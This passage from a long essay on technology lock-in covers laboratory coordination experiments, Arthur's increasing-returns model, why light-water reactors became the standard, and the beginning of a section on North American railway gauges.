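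Communication solves the problem when both firms prefer the same standard. Suppose each can announce its preferred standard before the first period. Neither gains by lying, so a firm announces "new" if its value is above 5. If both announce "new", both switch, so the firms with values of 5.5 and 5.8 no longer get stuck.

When the announcements differ, talking can reduce the firms' combined earnings. A firm that hears "old" knows that the other's value is below 5, so the chance that the other would follow drops from 70 to 40 percent. That raises the upper threshold to 6.2. Without talking, a firm with a value of 6.1 would lead, one with a value of 4.5 would follow, and they would earn 14.6 between them. After talking, both stay with the old technology and earn 14 between them, though the second firm earns more than it would have by following.

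### Playing the waiting game for money

Heggedal and colleagues had students in Oslo play 1,913 of these two-person games for cash. Each session had 16 to 20 people, and everyone played everyone else once. The instructions called the choices "circle" and "square", so nobody was swayed by the idea of keeping or replacing a technology.

People with values between the two thresholds usually followed their partner, much as Farrell and Saloner had assumed. They stayed 92 percent of the time when their partner had stayed and switched 90 percent of the time when their partner had switched. The figures were almost the same in the version where a lone switcher earned half as much.

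Leading was harder. Among people with values above 7, 92 percent led in the ordinary version, where they preferred the new standard whatever their partner did, but only 71 percent led when a lone switcher earned half as much. According to the theory, most of them should still have led, but doing so now depended on trusting a stranger to respond sensibly. Heggedal and colleagues could reproduce this pattern by assuming that people make more mistakes when those mistakes reduce their earnings only slightly. Excess inertia is therefore probably more common than the exact thresholds imply.

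In one further session, 20 people could send a message before choosing. Pairs who sent the same message earned 95 percent of the maximum possible, compared with 89 percent for similar pairs in the ordinary game, who couldn't communicate. One session is weak evidence, but the gain occurred where the theory predicts.

Heggedal and colleagues also calculated the effects of two subsidies that they didn't test on the students. One was a prize for leading a successful joint move, and the other was insurance for a leader whom nobody follows. Each unit of money spent on either raised payoffs by less than one unit, and the return fell as the subsidy grew. The guarantee to lone adopters in the earlier worked example cost nothing because both firms were certain to want the new technology once the other had it. Here 30 percent of partners will never want it, so whoever offers the insurance must often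 pay out.

### Markets of four people

The best-known experiment gives people more chances to correct a mistake. *The Quest for QWERTY* (Hossain and Morgan, 2009) tested whether a head start could make a market settle permanently on the worse of two platforms. HKUST (2010), the Hong Kong university where Hossain worked, reports that 80 people took part in groups of four. Each market lasted 15 periods. For the first five, only one platform was available, usually the worse one. The second platform then opened, and participants chose between the two in each of the remaining ten periods.

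Each group had two people of one type and two of another, who can be thought of as buyers and sellers. A platform was worth more to a seller if more buyers were on it and less if the other seller was on it too. Likewise, it was worth more to a buyer if more sellers were on it and less if the other buyer was. The next table shows a seller's earnings per period in one of the two versions, after the platform's access fee. The last column is from a later experiment.

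| Who else is on the seller's platform | Better platform | Worse platform | Worse platform, raised payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No buyers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One buyer and the other seller | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| One buyer, no other seller | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Both buyers and the other seller | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Both buyers, no other seller | 10 | 8 | 19 |

If all four people are on the worse platform, they earn 7 each, and anyone who leaves alone drops to 1. Staying there is therefore an equilibrium, although everyone would earn 9 if they all moved. (Splitting into two pairs, each with a buyer and a seller, is also stable.)

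Hossain and Morgan ran 60 of these markets, and all of them settled on a single platform, never the worse one. When the better platform arrived second and cost more to use, it took four periods to reach 90 percent of the market. When the worse platform arrived second, it attracted some users for about two periods and then lost them. Hossain and Morgan concluded that theorists worry about getting stuck on a worse platform far more than real markets justify. The economist Tyler Cowen agreed in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) that the theory should probably be abandoned, except for languages, where switching is very hard.

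The payoffs explain much of this success. In the stag hunt, the inferior choice is attractive because it is safe. Here a seller without buyers earned 1 on either platform, so the worse platform was no safer for someone unsure what others would choose. The better platform was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, and its rival's only advantage was the head start. Clark and colleagues' volunteers, who hardly ever reached the better outcome, could guarantee themselves 800 points by making the inferior choice and met a new stranger each round.

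Hossain, Minor and Morgan (2011), in *Competing Matchmakers*, again found that markets moved to the more efficient platform when the two differed mainly in quality. When the worse platform was the risk-dominant choice, however, the better platform's share stayed around 50 to 60 percent, compared with nearly 100 percent in the other versions of the experiment.

### Raising a payoff that nobody should receive

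Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated Hossain and Morgan's experiment in Oslo with the same software and instructions. Their 48 participants behaved much like those in Hong Kong. By the last of the three markets each person played, all four members of a group were on the better platform more than 90 percent of the time.

They then recruited another 60 people and changed one payoff for each pair of platforms. In the version shown above, a person who was the only one of their type on the worse platform, alongside both people of the other type, now earned 19 instead of 8. This should have made no difference to a group that had settled into a stable outcome, since nobody earns that payoff in any of them. It also didn't change anyone's best choice, whatever the others were doing, because staying was already best for a person in that position.

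Coordination on the better platform broke down in markets where the worse one had the head start. The better platform's share in the final ten periods of those markets was below 30 percent, and in the last market of one session, no group ever had all four members on it.

The table suggests how the extra payoff could keep people on the worse platform. Suppose all four people are there and one seller leaves for the better one. The remaining seller has both buyers and earns 19, over twice what anyone would earn if the whole group moved. A person who has earned 19 once has a strong reason to choose the worse platform again. Heggedal and Helland found that a simple learning rule, in which people repeat choices that have paid well, accounted for both the successes with the original payoffs and the failures with the raised ones. They interpret the raised payoff as a high rent, the extra profit that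 someone can make on a platform without competitors of their own type. An industry might have similar trouble if a firm could expect large profits as the only supplier of the worse technology.

With the raised payoffs, people changed platforms between periods 27 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent in the original game. Groups rarely settled on the worse platform and instead failed to reach any equilibrium. The experiment shows that a group can easily miss a better outcome, but it doesn't show the lock-in to a worse one that David described. Heggedal and Helland themselves say that these are not QWERTY outcomes.

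They did find that head starts mattered, though the effect was small with the original payoffs. In the version shown in the table, the better platform averaged 93 percent of the final market when the worse one came first and 99 percent when the better one did. With the raised payoffs, those averages were 24 and 51 percent. These comparisons involve only four or five groups on each side, but they suggest that a head start matters more when something else already makes coordination difficult.

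Whether risk dominance matters is less clear. Raising the payoff made the worse platform risk-dominant in one pair of platforms but not the other, yet coordination broke down in both. Heggedal and Helland therefore doubted that risk dominance was the cause. But with five groups per session, they could easily have missed a moderate difference. *Technology Adoption in Markets with Network Effects* (Keser, Suleymanova and Wey, 2012) found that payoff dominance and risk dominance both helped to explain people's choices in a technology adoption game. That result fits better with the pooled stag hunt experiments, in which people made the risky choice more often when it required less confidence in others.

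An earlier experiment came closer to a market with an installed base, because some people bought before others. In *Experimental Evidence on Product Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities* (2003), once a technology had a strong network among the first buyers, over 80 percent of the second group bought it, although it usually cost more. This is evidence that buyers follow earlier buyers, but not necessarily that they chose badly, since the larger network may have been worth the extra price.

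### Cash against electronic money

*Adoption of a New Payment Method* (Arifovic, Duffy and Jiang, 2017), published by the Bank of Canada, reports an experiment with larger groups and a more recognizable technology. In each market, seven buyers and seven sellers traded using either "payment 1", which stood for cash, or "payment 2", which stood for electronic money. Each trade was worth 1 each to the buyer and the seller. A cash trade cost each of them 0.5, and an electronic trade cost each of them 0.1.

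At the start of each market, buyers divided seven units of money between cash and electronic money, while sellers decided whether to pay a fixed fee to accept electronic money. All sellers had to accept cash. Each buyer then visited each seller once, and if a buyer had only electronic money left and the seller didn't accept it, they couldn't trade. The group repeated this for 20 markets.

The experiment used 168 people in twelve sessions, with four sessions at each of three fee levels. If everyone used cash, buyers and sellers each earned 3.5 per market. If everyone used electronic money, buyers earned 6.3 and sellers earned 6.3 minus the fee.

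| Fee | Seller's earnings if all use electronic money | Joint earnings, as share of the maximum | Meetings without a trade | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 4.7 | 94% | 0.8% | All four sessions reached or nearly reached full adoption |
| 2.8 | 3.5 | 81% | 5.6% | One session moved slowly toward adoption, three stayed mixed |
| 3.5 | 2.8 | about 75% | 8.6% | Three sessions moved back toward cash, one stayed mixed |

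At the highest fee, about three-quarters of sellers accepted electronic money in the first market, perhaps because they feared losing customers, but only 21 percent did in the last. In one session, buyers put 65 percent of their money into the electronic form at first and 6 percent by the end, when no seller would take it.

The return to cash was not a coordination failure in the strict sense, even though electronic money would have produced the highest total earnings at all three fees. Sellers earned 3.5 with cash and would have earned only 2.8 with electronic money. Full adoption was better for everyone only at the lowest fee, and there people reached it quickly. At the highest fee, sellers paid for the technology while buyers got most of the benefit. If each buyer had paid a seller 1 per market, sellers would have earned 3.8 and buyers 5.3, and both would have preferred electronic money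 to cash. The experiment provided no way to make such a payment.

Cash also had less of an advantage in the experiment than it would outside the laboratory. Participants started with no experience of using cash in the experiment, and buyers could put all their money into electronic money from the first market onward. Arifovic and colleagues did find that people responded to earlier markets, with buyers holding more electronic money when more sellers had accepted it in the previous market. Buyers also held more when they expected more sellers to accept it in the next.

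### From a laboratory to an industry

Soon after Hossain and Morgan presented their results, Tom Bozzo objected on an economics blog that they had left out the mechanism they were supposed to test. In Arthur's model, which David relied on, a technology becomes more valuable with every adoption, and users with different tastes arrive in random order. The laboratory platforms had fixed payoffs that depended only on who was there in the current period, and the same two people of each type were present throughout.

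Suppose an old technology gives each new user a payoff of 8, plus 1 for every person already using it, and a new technology gives 3, plus 2 for every person already using it. The first person compares 8 with 3 and chooses the old technology. The second compares 9 with 3, and the gap keeps growing. The fiftieth person gets 57 from the old technology, but would get 101 from the new one if everyone before them had chosen it. Nobody made an error, since each person chose the higher payoff available, and no single newcomer can reverse the result.

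The new technology would have left the first five users worse off by 15 in total, so this isn't a coordination failure in the strict sense either. Later users could easily have compensated them, but they weren't there to make the offer. Bozzo suggested that the missing market in such cases may be one where future users pay early ones.

Hossain and Morgan's groups could leave the worse platform at a much smaller loss. Someone who switched alone gave up 6 for one period. If the other three followed in the next period, everyone gained 2 per period, so the first to switch recovered the loss after three periods. The groups also had no machines to replace or habits to unlearn after the five periods of monopoly. In Heggedal and Helland's version of the experiment, a majority usually chose the better platform as soon as they were free to.

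Bozzo also pointed out that the payoffs resemble those of a marketplace more than those of a keyboard. He imagined the two types as graphic designers and accountants choosing computers. In the experiment, a designer would benefit when accountants bought the same computer but never when another designer did. This makes sense for sellers on an auction site, who compete for the same customers, but is odd for a technology whose users share software and advice. But Bozzo was wrong to describe the game as having only one equilibrium. Hossain and Morgan's groups could have stayed on the worse platform, so it is informative that none did.

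Groups of four also find it unusually easy to switch, because each member has to trust only three others. The payment experiment had 14 people and still reached full adoption when both sides stood to gain, but participants could see how many sellers had accepted electronic money in earlier markets. An industry with thousands of users seldom gets such quick and complete feedback.

The most important difference may be that the participants knew exactly what each technology would pay. In the waiting game, people knew their own value but not their partner's. Heggedal and colleagues contrast their results with those of Brindisi, Çelen and Hyndman, who ran a game with the same order of moves but made people uncertain about the underlying payoffs. The other player's choice had much less influence in that game. A firm considering a new technology usually faces both kinds of uncertainty, so it may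 not follow a pioneer as readily as the students in Oslo did.

The experiments are good evidence that a head start alone is not enough to keep people on a worse technology. They are much weaker evidence about industries in which early adoption lowers costs or leaves behind equipment that is expensive to replace. A laboratory market with those features and payoffs like the ones above would very probably get stuck, but the experimenter would have chosen the payoffs. Finding out whether any real industry has similar payoffs requires studying its costs and history.

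## Nuclear reactors: how light water became the standard design

Most nuclear power reactors use ordinary water, which engineers call light water, both to cool the core and to slow the neutrons inside it. In *Nuclear Power Reactors*, Cowan (1990) described light water as inferior to other designs and traced its success to the US Navy, which developed it early for submarines. By the time there was a market for nuclear power stations, light water had a long lead. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, had already worked out how, and under what conditions, such a lead can become permanent.

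### Arthur's model

Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Buyers arrive one at a time, and each must choose when an old machine wears out. Each buyer takes whichever technology offers the higher return at that moment and keeps it in its original form, without later improvements. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price to attract buyers.

There are equal numbers of two types of buyer, R and S. R buyers naturally prefer A and S buyers naturally prefer B, but both types also gain from earlier adoptions, because a technology improves as people gain experience with it. If *nA* and *nB* are the numbers of buyers who have already chosen A and B, the payoffs are as follows.

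| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| R buyer | *aR* + *r* × *nA* | *bR* + *r* × *nB* |
| S buyer | *aS* + *s* × *nA* | *bS* + *s* × *nB* |

Here *aR* is larger than *bR*, *bS* is larger than *aS*, and *r* and *s*, the gains from each earlier adoption, are positive. An S buyer chooses A over B when *aS* + *s* × *nA* is larger than *bS* + *s* × *nB*, which happens when A's lead, *nA* − *nB*, is larger than (*bS* − *aS*)/*s*. Likewise, an R buyer chooses B over A when B's lead is larger than (*aR* − *bR*)/*r*. The required lead increases with the strength of the buyer's natural preference and decreases with the gain from each earlier adoption.

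Suppose that each earlier adoption adds 1 to everyone's payoff. An R buyer gets 8 + *nA* from A and 4.5 + *nB* from B, while an S buyer gets 5 + *nA* from A and 7.5 + *nB* from B. S buyers choose A once it leads by 3, and R buyers choose B once it leads by 4. Until either happens, all buyers follow their own tastes, so each R buyer raises A's lead by one and each S buyer lowers it by one. To an observer who doesn't know which type will come next, the lead follows a random walk, like a gambler's winnings on a series of fair coin tosses.

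The walk has to end because six R buyers in a row would take A to its threshold from any point between the two thresholds, and such a run will occur sooner or later if nothing else ends the contest first. Once A is 3 ahead, both types of buyer choose A, and every purchase increases its lead. If A gets 10 ahead, an S buyer would need a subsidy of more than 7.5 to choose B, and the subsidy needed keeps rising.

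We can calculate the chance that A wins because a fair walk ends, on average, where it started. If A wins with probability *P*, the walk ends at +3 with probability *P* and at −4 with probability 1 − *P*, so 3*P* − 4(1 − *P*) = 0 and *P* is 4/7, or 57 percent. A's chance rises to 71 percent if the first buyer is an R and falls to 43 percent if the first buyer is an S. The contest lasts an average of 12 purchases.

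In this example, the buyers' average payoff would be 0.5 higher if everyone used A than if everyone used B, yet B wins three times in seven. Even when R buyers outnumber S buyers three to two, B still has a 15 percent chance of winning, according to a formula in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*.

All this depends on returns that keep rising. If each adoption made a technology less attractive, buyers would turn to whichever one was behind, and the two would share the market. Arthur expected most ways of generating power to work this way. Hydroelectricity, for instance, gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out. Two technologies can also coexist if experience eventually stops improving them, which matters for reactors.

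### Paying for a slow start

*Path Dependence* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1998) reprints a simpler example from a later paper by Arthur, in which all the buyers are alike and B improves three times as fast as A.

| Earlier adoptions | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 20 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 19 | 25 | 34 |

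The first buyer chooses A, with a payoff of 10, over B, with a payoff of 4, and the rest follow. If payoffs rise after every ten buyers, 100 buyers earn a total of 1,450 from A, when they would have earned 1,750 from B. With fewer than 70 buyers, though, A is the better choice for the group.

Getting B started early would not have cost much. The first ten buyers would each have needed a subsidy of 6 to prefer B, and the next ten a subsidy of 3. After that, B's return would at least match that of an unused A. A sponsor could therefore have spent slightly more than 90 and made the buyers 300 better off in total. Once 50 buyers have chosen A, getting B started costs 260. If only 50 more buyers are expected, that is no longer worthwhile, because they would earn 850 from A and 500 from B, even though the group would have done better with B from the start.

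Liebowitz and Margolis reply, as they did with the two towns, that whoever owned B would have paid the 90. (By this table, the better town's limit in their earlier article should be 1,750 rather than 2,090, which is still more than the rival's 1,450.) They also argue that the trap requires the slow starter to gain more from each adoption than its rival, and they see no general reason why it should. The trap in this table does require that, but in the version with two types of buyer, the worse technology can win even though both improve at the same rate.

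The model fits reactors in some ways. A utility that needs a power station can't wait for a better design, and once its plant is finished, it benefits little from later buyers' experience. But unlike in the model, firms owned reactor designs and cut prices.

### A reactor for submarines

In a reactor, uranium atoms split and release heat and neutrons, and the neutrons split more atoms. Most designs need a moderator, a material that slows the neutrons enough to keep the reaction going, and all of them need a coolant to carry away the heat. Light water can do both jobs, but it also absorbs neutrons, so the fuel must be enriched to contain more of the uranium that splits easily. Heavy water, whose hydrogen is the heavier form called deuterium, absorbs far fewer, so Canada's Candu reactors can use natural uranium. Britain and France also started with natural uranium, using graphite as the moderator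 and gas as the coolant. The United States already had enrichment plants from its weapons program, so needing enriched fuel was less of a drawback there.

Submarines of the 1940s ran on diesel engines, which need air. After the war the US Navy worked on a snorkel, on a diesel engine that reused its own exhaust mixed with stored oxygen, and on nuclear power. Alvin Weinberg and a team at Oak Ridge National Laboratory suggested a reactor that used pressurized water. According to What is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Development History*, they chose water because naval engineers already understood water systems and because neutrons travel only a fifth as far in water as in graphite, so the core could be very compact. Water also shielded the crew from radiation, as Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design* notes.

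These are good reasons for using light water in a submarine, but only familiarity matters much in a power station, which has plenty of room. Some of the engineers who took over the submarine design had just come from a cancelled power station project, a gas-cooled reactor with pebble-shaped fuel.

Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's program, settled on water before studies of other options were complete, according to Cowan. The navy also had a sodium-cooled prototype for a second submarine, the *Seawolf*, but water soon dominated. By the end of 1960 the navy had launched 13 nuclear ships and had 33 more under construction. Westinghouse and General Electric, its two main reactor suppliers, had by then finished or started eight power reactors in the United States and Europe.

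The first large American nuclear power station, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, was a by-product of the navy's plans. Rickover wanted a reactor for an aircraft carrier. When that project was in doubt, he proposed a civilian plant as a fallback because it would teach his engineers things they could later use on a carrier. The Atomic Energy Commission, the government agency responsible for nuclear development, wanted to do more research first but lost the argument.

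### Fixed prices and borrowed confidence

Nobody at the time could say which design would produce the cheapest electricity. Cowan cites Theodore Stern's 1954 summary of cost studies, which put the boiling-water reactor, a type of light-water reactor, at 6.4 mills (tenths of a cent) per kilowatt-hour. A fast breeder, which makes new fuel as it runs, came to 6.5 mills, a pressurized-water reactor to 6.8, and a sodium-graphite reactor to 10.3. Stern warned that even the gap between 6.4 and 10.3 might be within the margin of uncertainty.

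Utilities began buying more reactors when the manufacturers took on the financial risk. In 1963 General Electric announced a plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, under a turnkey contract, which fixed the price before construction and made the manufacturer pay any unforeseen costs. The plant was supposed to generate power at 4 mills, 60 percent less than the costs the Atomic Energy Commission had quoted a year earlier. Westinghouse offered turnkey contracts too, and between 1962 and 1965 American utilities ordered 13 nuclear stations.

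This looks much like the below-cost selling Liebowitz and Margolis have in mind, but here the sellers were the two firms the navy had already paid to learn about light water. A company with a different design would have needed to match their prices without the same navy-funded experience. Selling below cost helps the better technology win only if its owner has as much money and confidence as the rival's owner, and there is no particular reason to think that was the case here.

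France had its own gas-graphite design and hoped that Euratom, the nuclear organization of the six original members of the European Community, would spread it across Europe. The American government offered European buyers subsidies, but only for reactor types that had been tested in the United States. Cowan thinks this policy considerably helped Westinghouse, General Electric and their European subsidiaries.

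Europeans' willingness to drop gas-graphite then gave American utilities another reason to believe in light water, and Europeans took the rush of American orders as a sign of a technical breakthrough. But those orders were based more on manufacturers' promises than on results. In 1968, the largest light-water reactor that had run for at least a year had a capacity of 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year had a planned capacity of 926 megawatts. Irwin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian, whose history of the industry Cowan draws on, stress that many utilities bought reactors expecting the next, larger generation to bring savings that never materialized.

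That process differs from the one in Arthur's model, where actual improvements drive adoption and buyers know exactly what return each technology offers when they choose. Reactor buyers were responding to expected improvements. Arthur did allow for something like this, and thought that beliefs about which technology will prevail could be self-fulfilling even if people had very little basis for them.

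### Learning by doing and untried designs

In Cowan's account, increasing returns come mainly from learning by doing, the improvement that producers and users get from practice, because a utility gains nothing directly from owning the same kind of reactor as another. Cowan cites an estimate by the economist Martin Zimmerman that completing the first plant lowered the cost of later ones by 12 percent, and completing the second lowered it by a further 4 percent.

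On these figures, a third plant costs about 84 percent as much as the first. Suppose a rival design had started at the same cost and learned at the same rate, but two plants later. Its first plant would have cost more than a plant of the established design by 16 percent of the original price, and its second by 4 percent. After that, the two designs would have cost the same. Catching up would have cost about a fifth of the price of one plant, which a government or a large manufacturer could have afforded.

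So learning from construction, at least as Zimmerman measured it, seems too small and too brief to explain why light water kept its lead. It levels off in the way that allows two technologies to share a market. But the suppliers had also gained years of practice from submarine reactors before they built many power stations, and Cowan cites work on how plants become more reliable as their operators gain experience. A rival would have had to make up for these kinds of learning as well.

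Uncertainty probably held rival designs back more. No one knows how good a reactor design is until somebody has built one and run it for years. Cowan had earlier analyzed this problem as a "multiarmed bandit", a slot machine with several arms that pay out at different rates, where the player learns about an arm only by pulling it.

Suppose a proven design is worth 5 to a utility. An untried one is equally likely to be worth 8 or 1, so its average value is 4.5. A utility that needs one plant buys the proven design, but a buyer that needs ten should try the new design once. If it is worth 8, the other nine plants can be the same and the total is 80. If it is worth 1, the other nine can use the proven design and the total is 46. The average is 63, compared with 50 for ten proven plants.

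Ten separate utilities could together make the same gain, but the first to try the new design would expect to lose 0.5, while each of the others would expect to gain 1.5. Unless the others pay one utility to go first, none of them tries the new design or learns whether it is worth 8, and they keep gaining experience with the proven design.

A bad first trial can also lead people to abandon a design too soon. Christopher Hinton, who led the construction of Britain's early reactors, illustrated this at a United Nations conference with the example of Richard Trevithick, whose high-pressure steam engine blew up on the Thames and killed eight men. Hinton thought the accident had set back the steam engine by many years. Someone who tries each design once and drops the one that fails may be acting sensibly but still reject the best design.

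Research followed the orders for reactors, and manufacturers worked to enlarge the navy's design. According to Physics Today, the national laboratories did nearly all of the main reactor research. Their priorities were also tied to the navy's success. In 1964 Milton Shaw, who had become prominent through the success at Shippingport, took charge of the Atomic Energy Commission's division for reactor development.

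European trials of heavy water were small. Sweden completed a 10-megawatt reactor in 1964 and shut it down ten years later. In 1967 France started up a 70-megawatt reactor and Britain a 92-megawatt one. These offered limited guidance to a utility about to order a light-water plant ten times as large, and building a bigger one depended on orders that the small ones were unlikely to attract. An early buyer can lock in a line of research as well as a product, because engineers know most about the design that people already buy, and improving it looks like a safer use of the next research budget than studying another.

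### Was light water worse?

Cowan's case against light water relies partly on load factor, which is a plant's actual output as a share of what it would produce running constantly at full power. In figures up to 1987, heavy-water reactors had higher load factors than light-water ones. Averaging by country instead of by reactor made light water look much better, mostly because Belgium and Sweden ran their plants extremely well, but heavy water stayed ahead.

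These figures don't allow for differences in regulation, as Cowan acknowledges. They are also weak evidence about cost, because a plant that runs almost all the time can still be expensive to build. Candu reactors can be refuelled without shutting down, which raises their load factors whatever their electricity costs. For Candu's costs, Cowan used a paper from a symposium on the reactor and a report from Ontario Hydro, the utility that ran most of them. One of the two cost estimates assumes that the plants would run as well as if Ontario Hydro managed them. The estimates may be right, but the people who produced them had an interest in the result, as Dvorak did with his own keyboard.

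Britain is the closest thing to a test, because it rejected light water and built another design at full scale. In the 1960s it chose the advanced gas-cooled reactor (AGR), which kept the graphite and gas of its earlier plants but ran hotter and used enriched fuel. Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme* attributes the choice to influential scientists and engineers in the civil service. Skeptics worked in separate departments and never combined their objections into a convincing case.

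The economist David Henderson later judged Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactor (AGR) program to be one of the government's biggest policy errors. Dungeness B was the first AGR station to start construction, in 1965, and it supplied no electricity until 1983. However, Cowan observed in 1990 that AGRs had been more reliable than other reactor types since the mid-1980s.

Both judgments can be correct, since reactors that were a disaster to build may run well afterwards. Together they make it hard to believe that gas cooling was an obviously better option that everyone else had ignored. A supporter of gas cooling could still answer that Britain was the only country to build AGRs and had to make every mistake itself, and that later ones might have been cheap if the rest of the world had built them too.

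Liebowitz and Margolis call this sort of argument hypothetical path dependence. They object that it can't be refuted, because nobody can know what engineers would have learned if they had spent the last few decades on a different technology. The objection applies directly to Cowan, who defines the superior technology as the one that would bring the largest net benefit if it survived. That is the right question, but nobody can answer it from the records of an industry that put most of its effort into light water. The records do show that heavy water was a serious competitor despite much less development. This is some reason to suspect that it would have done well with more, but it is well short of showing that light water was the wrong choice.

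### Was the navy's choice a coordination failure?

The navy was right to want light water reactors in submarines, even if the design is wrong for power stations. Any harm to utilities was a side effect that the navy had no reason to consider. The navy also wasn't playing a coordination game with utilities, since its best choice didn't depend on what they would do years later.

The utilities might have been in a coordination failure, but there is no good evidence that they would all have gained from switching to another design together, or that each held back only because the others did. Utilities in the 1960s bought light water because two large companies offered it at a low, guaranteed price, and the estimates didn't identify a better design. If light water was a mistake, it looks like one of the second degree, meaning that nobody could have recognized it in time.

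The failure to test more designs at full size is a better candidate for a coordination failure, though only in the loose sense. Whoever ran the first trials would have paid for knowledge that everyone could use. A government can pay for such trials, and the Atomic Energy Commission did study several designs. But it had wanted more research before Shippingport, and once the large orders came in, a fair comparison would have required paying for full-size plants that no utility was asking for.

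It matters that the early buyer was military. Liebowitz and Margolis limit their doubts about lock-in to markets, and are less confident about government choices, where nobody profits from supplying a better alternative. The reactor case therefore isn't much of a counterexample to their view, but it does weaken the idea that a central decision-maker cures lock-in. A large buyer can start a bandwagon, as Farrell and Klemperer pointed out, and may want something different from later buyers. In Britain the central buyer was choosing reactors for power stations, yet may have done worse.

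Utilities also benefited from the navy's choice of light water, because the navy paid for years of development that they would otherwise have had to fund themselves or do without. A different design might have been better, but choosing it might equally have meant a later start and fewer plants.

### Other designs now

Light water never took the whole market, unlike the winning technology in Arthur's model. Canada stayed with heavy water, and in December 2023 China began commercial operation of a gas-cooled plant with pebble fuel, the same general idea that the American engineers had to give up in the 1940s. Chinese researchers have also been working on molten-salt reactors, which Understanding Society's *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) predicted would be cheaper and much safer than light water. Those plants didn't yet exist, and Oyster Creek showed that such forecasts can be unreliable.

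The British government recently held a competition for funding to develop a small reactor. All four finalists were light-water designs, and the winner was a 470-megawatt reactor from Rolls-Royce. Crooked Timber's *Paper reactors and paper tigers* (2025) describes a series of announcements by American firms that they would build small reactors in Britain without subsidy. The most ambitious came from X-energy, an Amazon-backed company, which suggested up to a dozen gas-cooled pebble-bed units. This is still far from an order, but a dozen identical plants would at least give engineers repeated practice with the design, which they never had with most of light water's rivals.

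Licensing still favors light water. Understanding Society argues that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote its rules around light water once the industry had settled on it, and that this helps explain why the United States gave up on molten salt. Rules about water pressure and metal fuel rods are of little use for judging a reactor that has neither. The first company to apply with a different design has to help the regulator work out what to ask, and later applicants benefit. The first company to build a trial plant faces the same problem, but a license applicant may spend the money before it has built anything.

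Fuel is a complement to the reactor, and a new reactor design can require a new fuel factory. X-energy's pebbles contain tiny coated particles of uranium mixed with graphite, so a factory that makes fuel rods for light-water plants can't simply switch to making them. A fuel company wants to see reactors before it builds a factory, and a utility wants to see a factory before it orders a reactor that may run for decades, so in this case the firms may really be waiting for each other. A single company could solve this by making both the reactors and the fuel, or a government could guarantee to buy the first fuel.

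Small inducements are unlikely to displace light water. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009), in *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories*, simulated Arthur's model with 20,000 adopters and found that even very large changes in the network effects usually left the winner in place. When the winner was displaced, the market tended to switch entirely to the other technology. They conclude that breaking out generally takes a third influence besides the technology and the market, such as a political decision. The navy was such an influence when it paid for light water without needing it to produce cheap electricity. Another design would probably need a buyer similarly willing to pay for the first several plants, this time for use as power stations.

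## Railways: track gauge in North America and freight couplings in Europe

Railway companies have less freedom to choose their own equipment than utilities have to choose reactors, because a freight car must fit the track of every line it crosses and the coupling of every car next to it. Between 1866 and 1886, North American railways converted tracks of many different widths to a nearly uniform gauge, and most of the South changed over in two days. European freight railways also want to replace an old standard, the heavy screw coupling that workers fasten by hand between wagons, but they still use it after decades of plans and trials.

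### How North America got nine railway regions

Track gauge is the distance between the inside faces of the two rails. The most common gauge, 4 feet 8½ inches, goes back to mining tramways near Newcastle, where the engineer George Stephenson tested early steam locomotives. The tramways used 4 feet 8 inches, and Stephenson added half an inch to give the wheels more room on the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. A rival team had proposed 5 feet 6 inches for the same line.

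American engineers visited Stephenson's railway and copied its gauge, some only roughly. New York's railroad commissioners advised in 1832 that the width "should be about five feet". By then American lines had four gauges between 4 feet 8½ inches and 5 feet, according to Puffert's *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890* (2000). From the late 1830s, other engineers chose 5 feet 6 inches or 6 feet, expecting wider track to allow more powerful locomotives and a smoother ride.

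By the mid-1860s the eastern half of North America had nine regions, each with a prevailing gauge. Three separate regions used 4 feet 8½ inches: New England with most of New York, the mid-Atlantic states, and the Midwest beyond Ohio. Ohio and New Jersey used 4 feet 10 inches, the South used 5 feet, and eastern Canada and the southern states west of the Mississippi used 5 feet 6 inches. The Erie Railroad and its partners had a 6-foot route from New York to the Mississippi. In the 1870s, narrow-gauge lines, usually 3 feet wide, added a sixth common gauge.

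Some of these regions owed their gauge to accidents. Promoters of an early Ohio railway liked the whistle on a 4-foot-10-gauge locomotive left over from a canceled order, so they bought it and built their track to fit. In the South, most of the pioneering lines used 4 feet 8½ inches and stayed small. But a 5-foot line from Charleston grew, as the city's merchants promoted a chain of railways westward that reached the Mississippi at Memphis in 1857. Other companies adopted its gauge so they could connect to it.

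New lines nearly always used the gauge of any railway they touched, because this let the two exchange cars and few people in the early years expected freight to go much farther by rail. Each company chose sensibly, but together their choices divided the network into areas that ordinary cars couldn't travel between. An unsigned writer in the *American Rail-road Journal* had predicted in 1832 that the different widths would cause "an infinitude of vexations, transfers and delays". In 1865, a train starting from an average point could reach only 18 percent of the continent's track without a break of gauge.

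Some railway promoters wanted breaks of gauge. The Erie's promoters hoped to keep the traffic of southern New York to themselves, and the backers of a railway from Montreal to Portland, Maine, didn't want Canadian trade to continue to Boston. More foresight would have produced more uniformity, but probably not a single gauge.

### A simulated continent

Puffert's *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks* (2001) uses a computer model to test how much chance could matter. The model has 256 railway lines on a grid and two gauges, broad and narrow. It adapts Arthur's model of competing technologies to a setting where neighbors matter most. Lines open in random order, except that a site next to an existing line is ten times as likely to be chosen next as an isolated one. Each line has a random preference between the gauges, worth at most 0.5. Sharing a gauge with a neighbor is worth 1, and each line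 in the connected network of that gauge adds another 0.08. A line that touches one existing railway always matches its gauge, because it gains at least 1.08 by matching and gives up at most 0.5.

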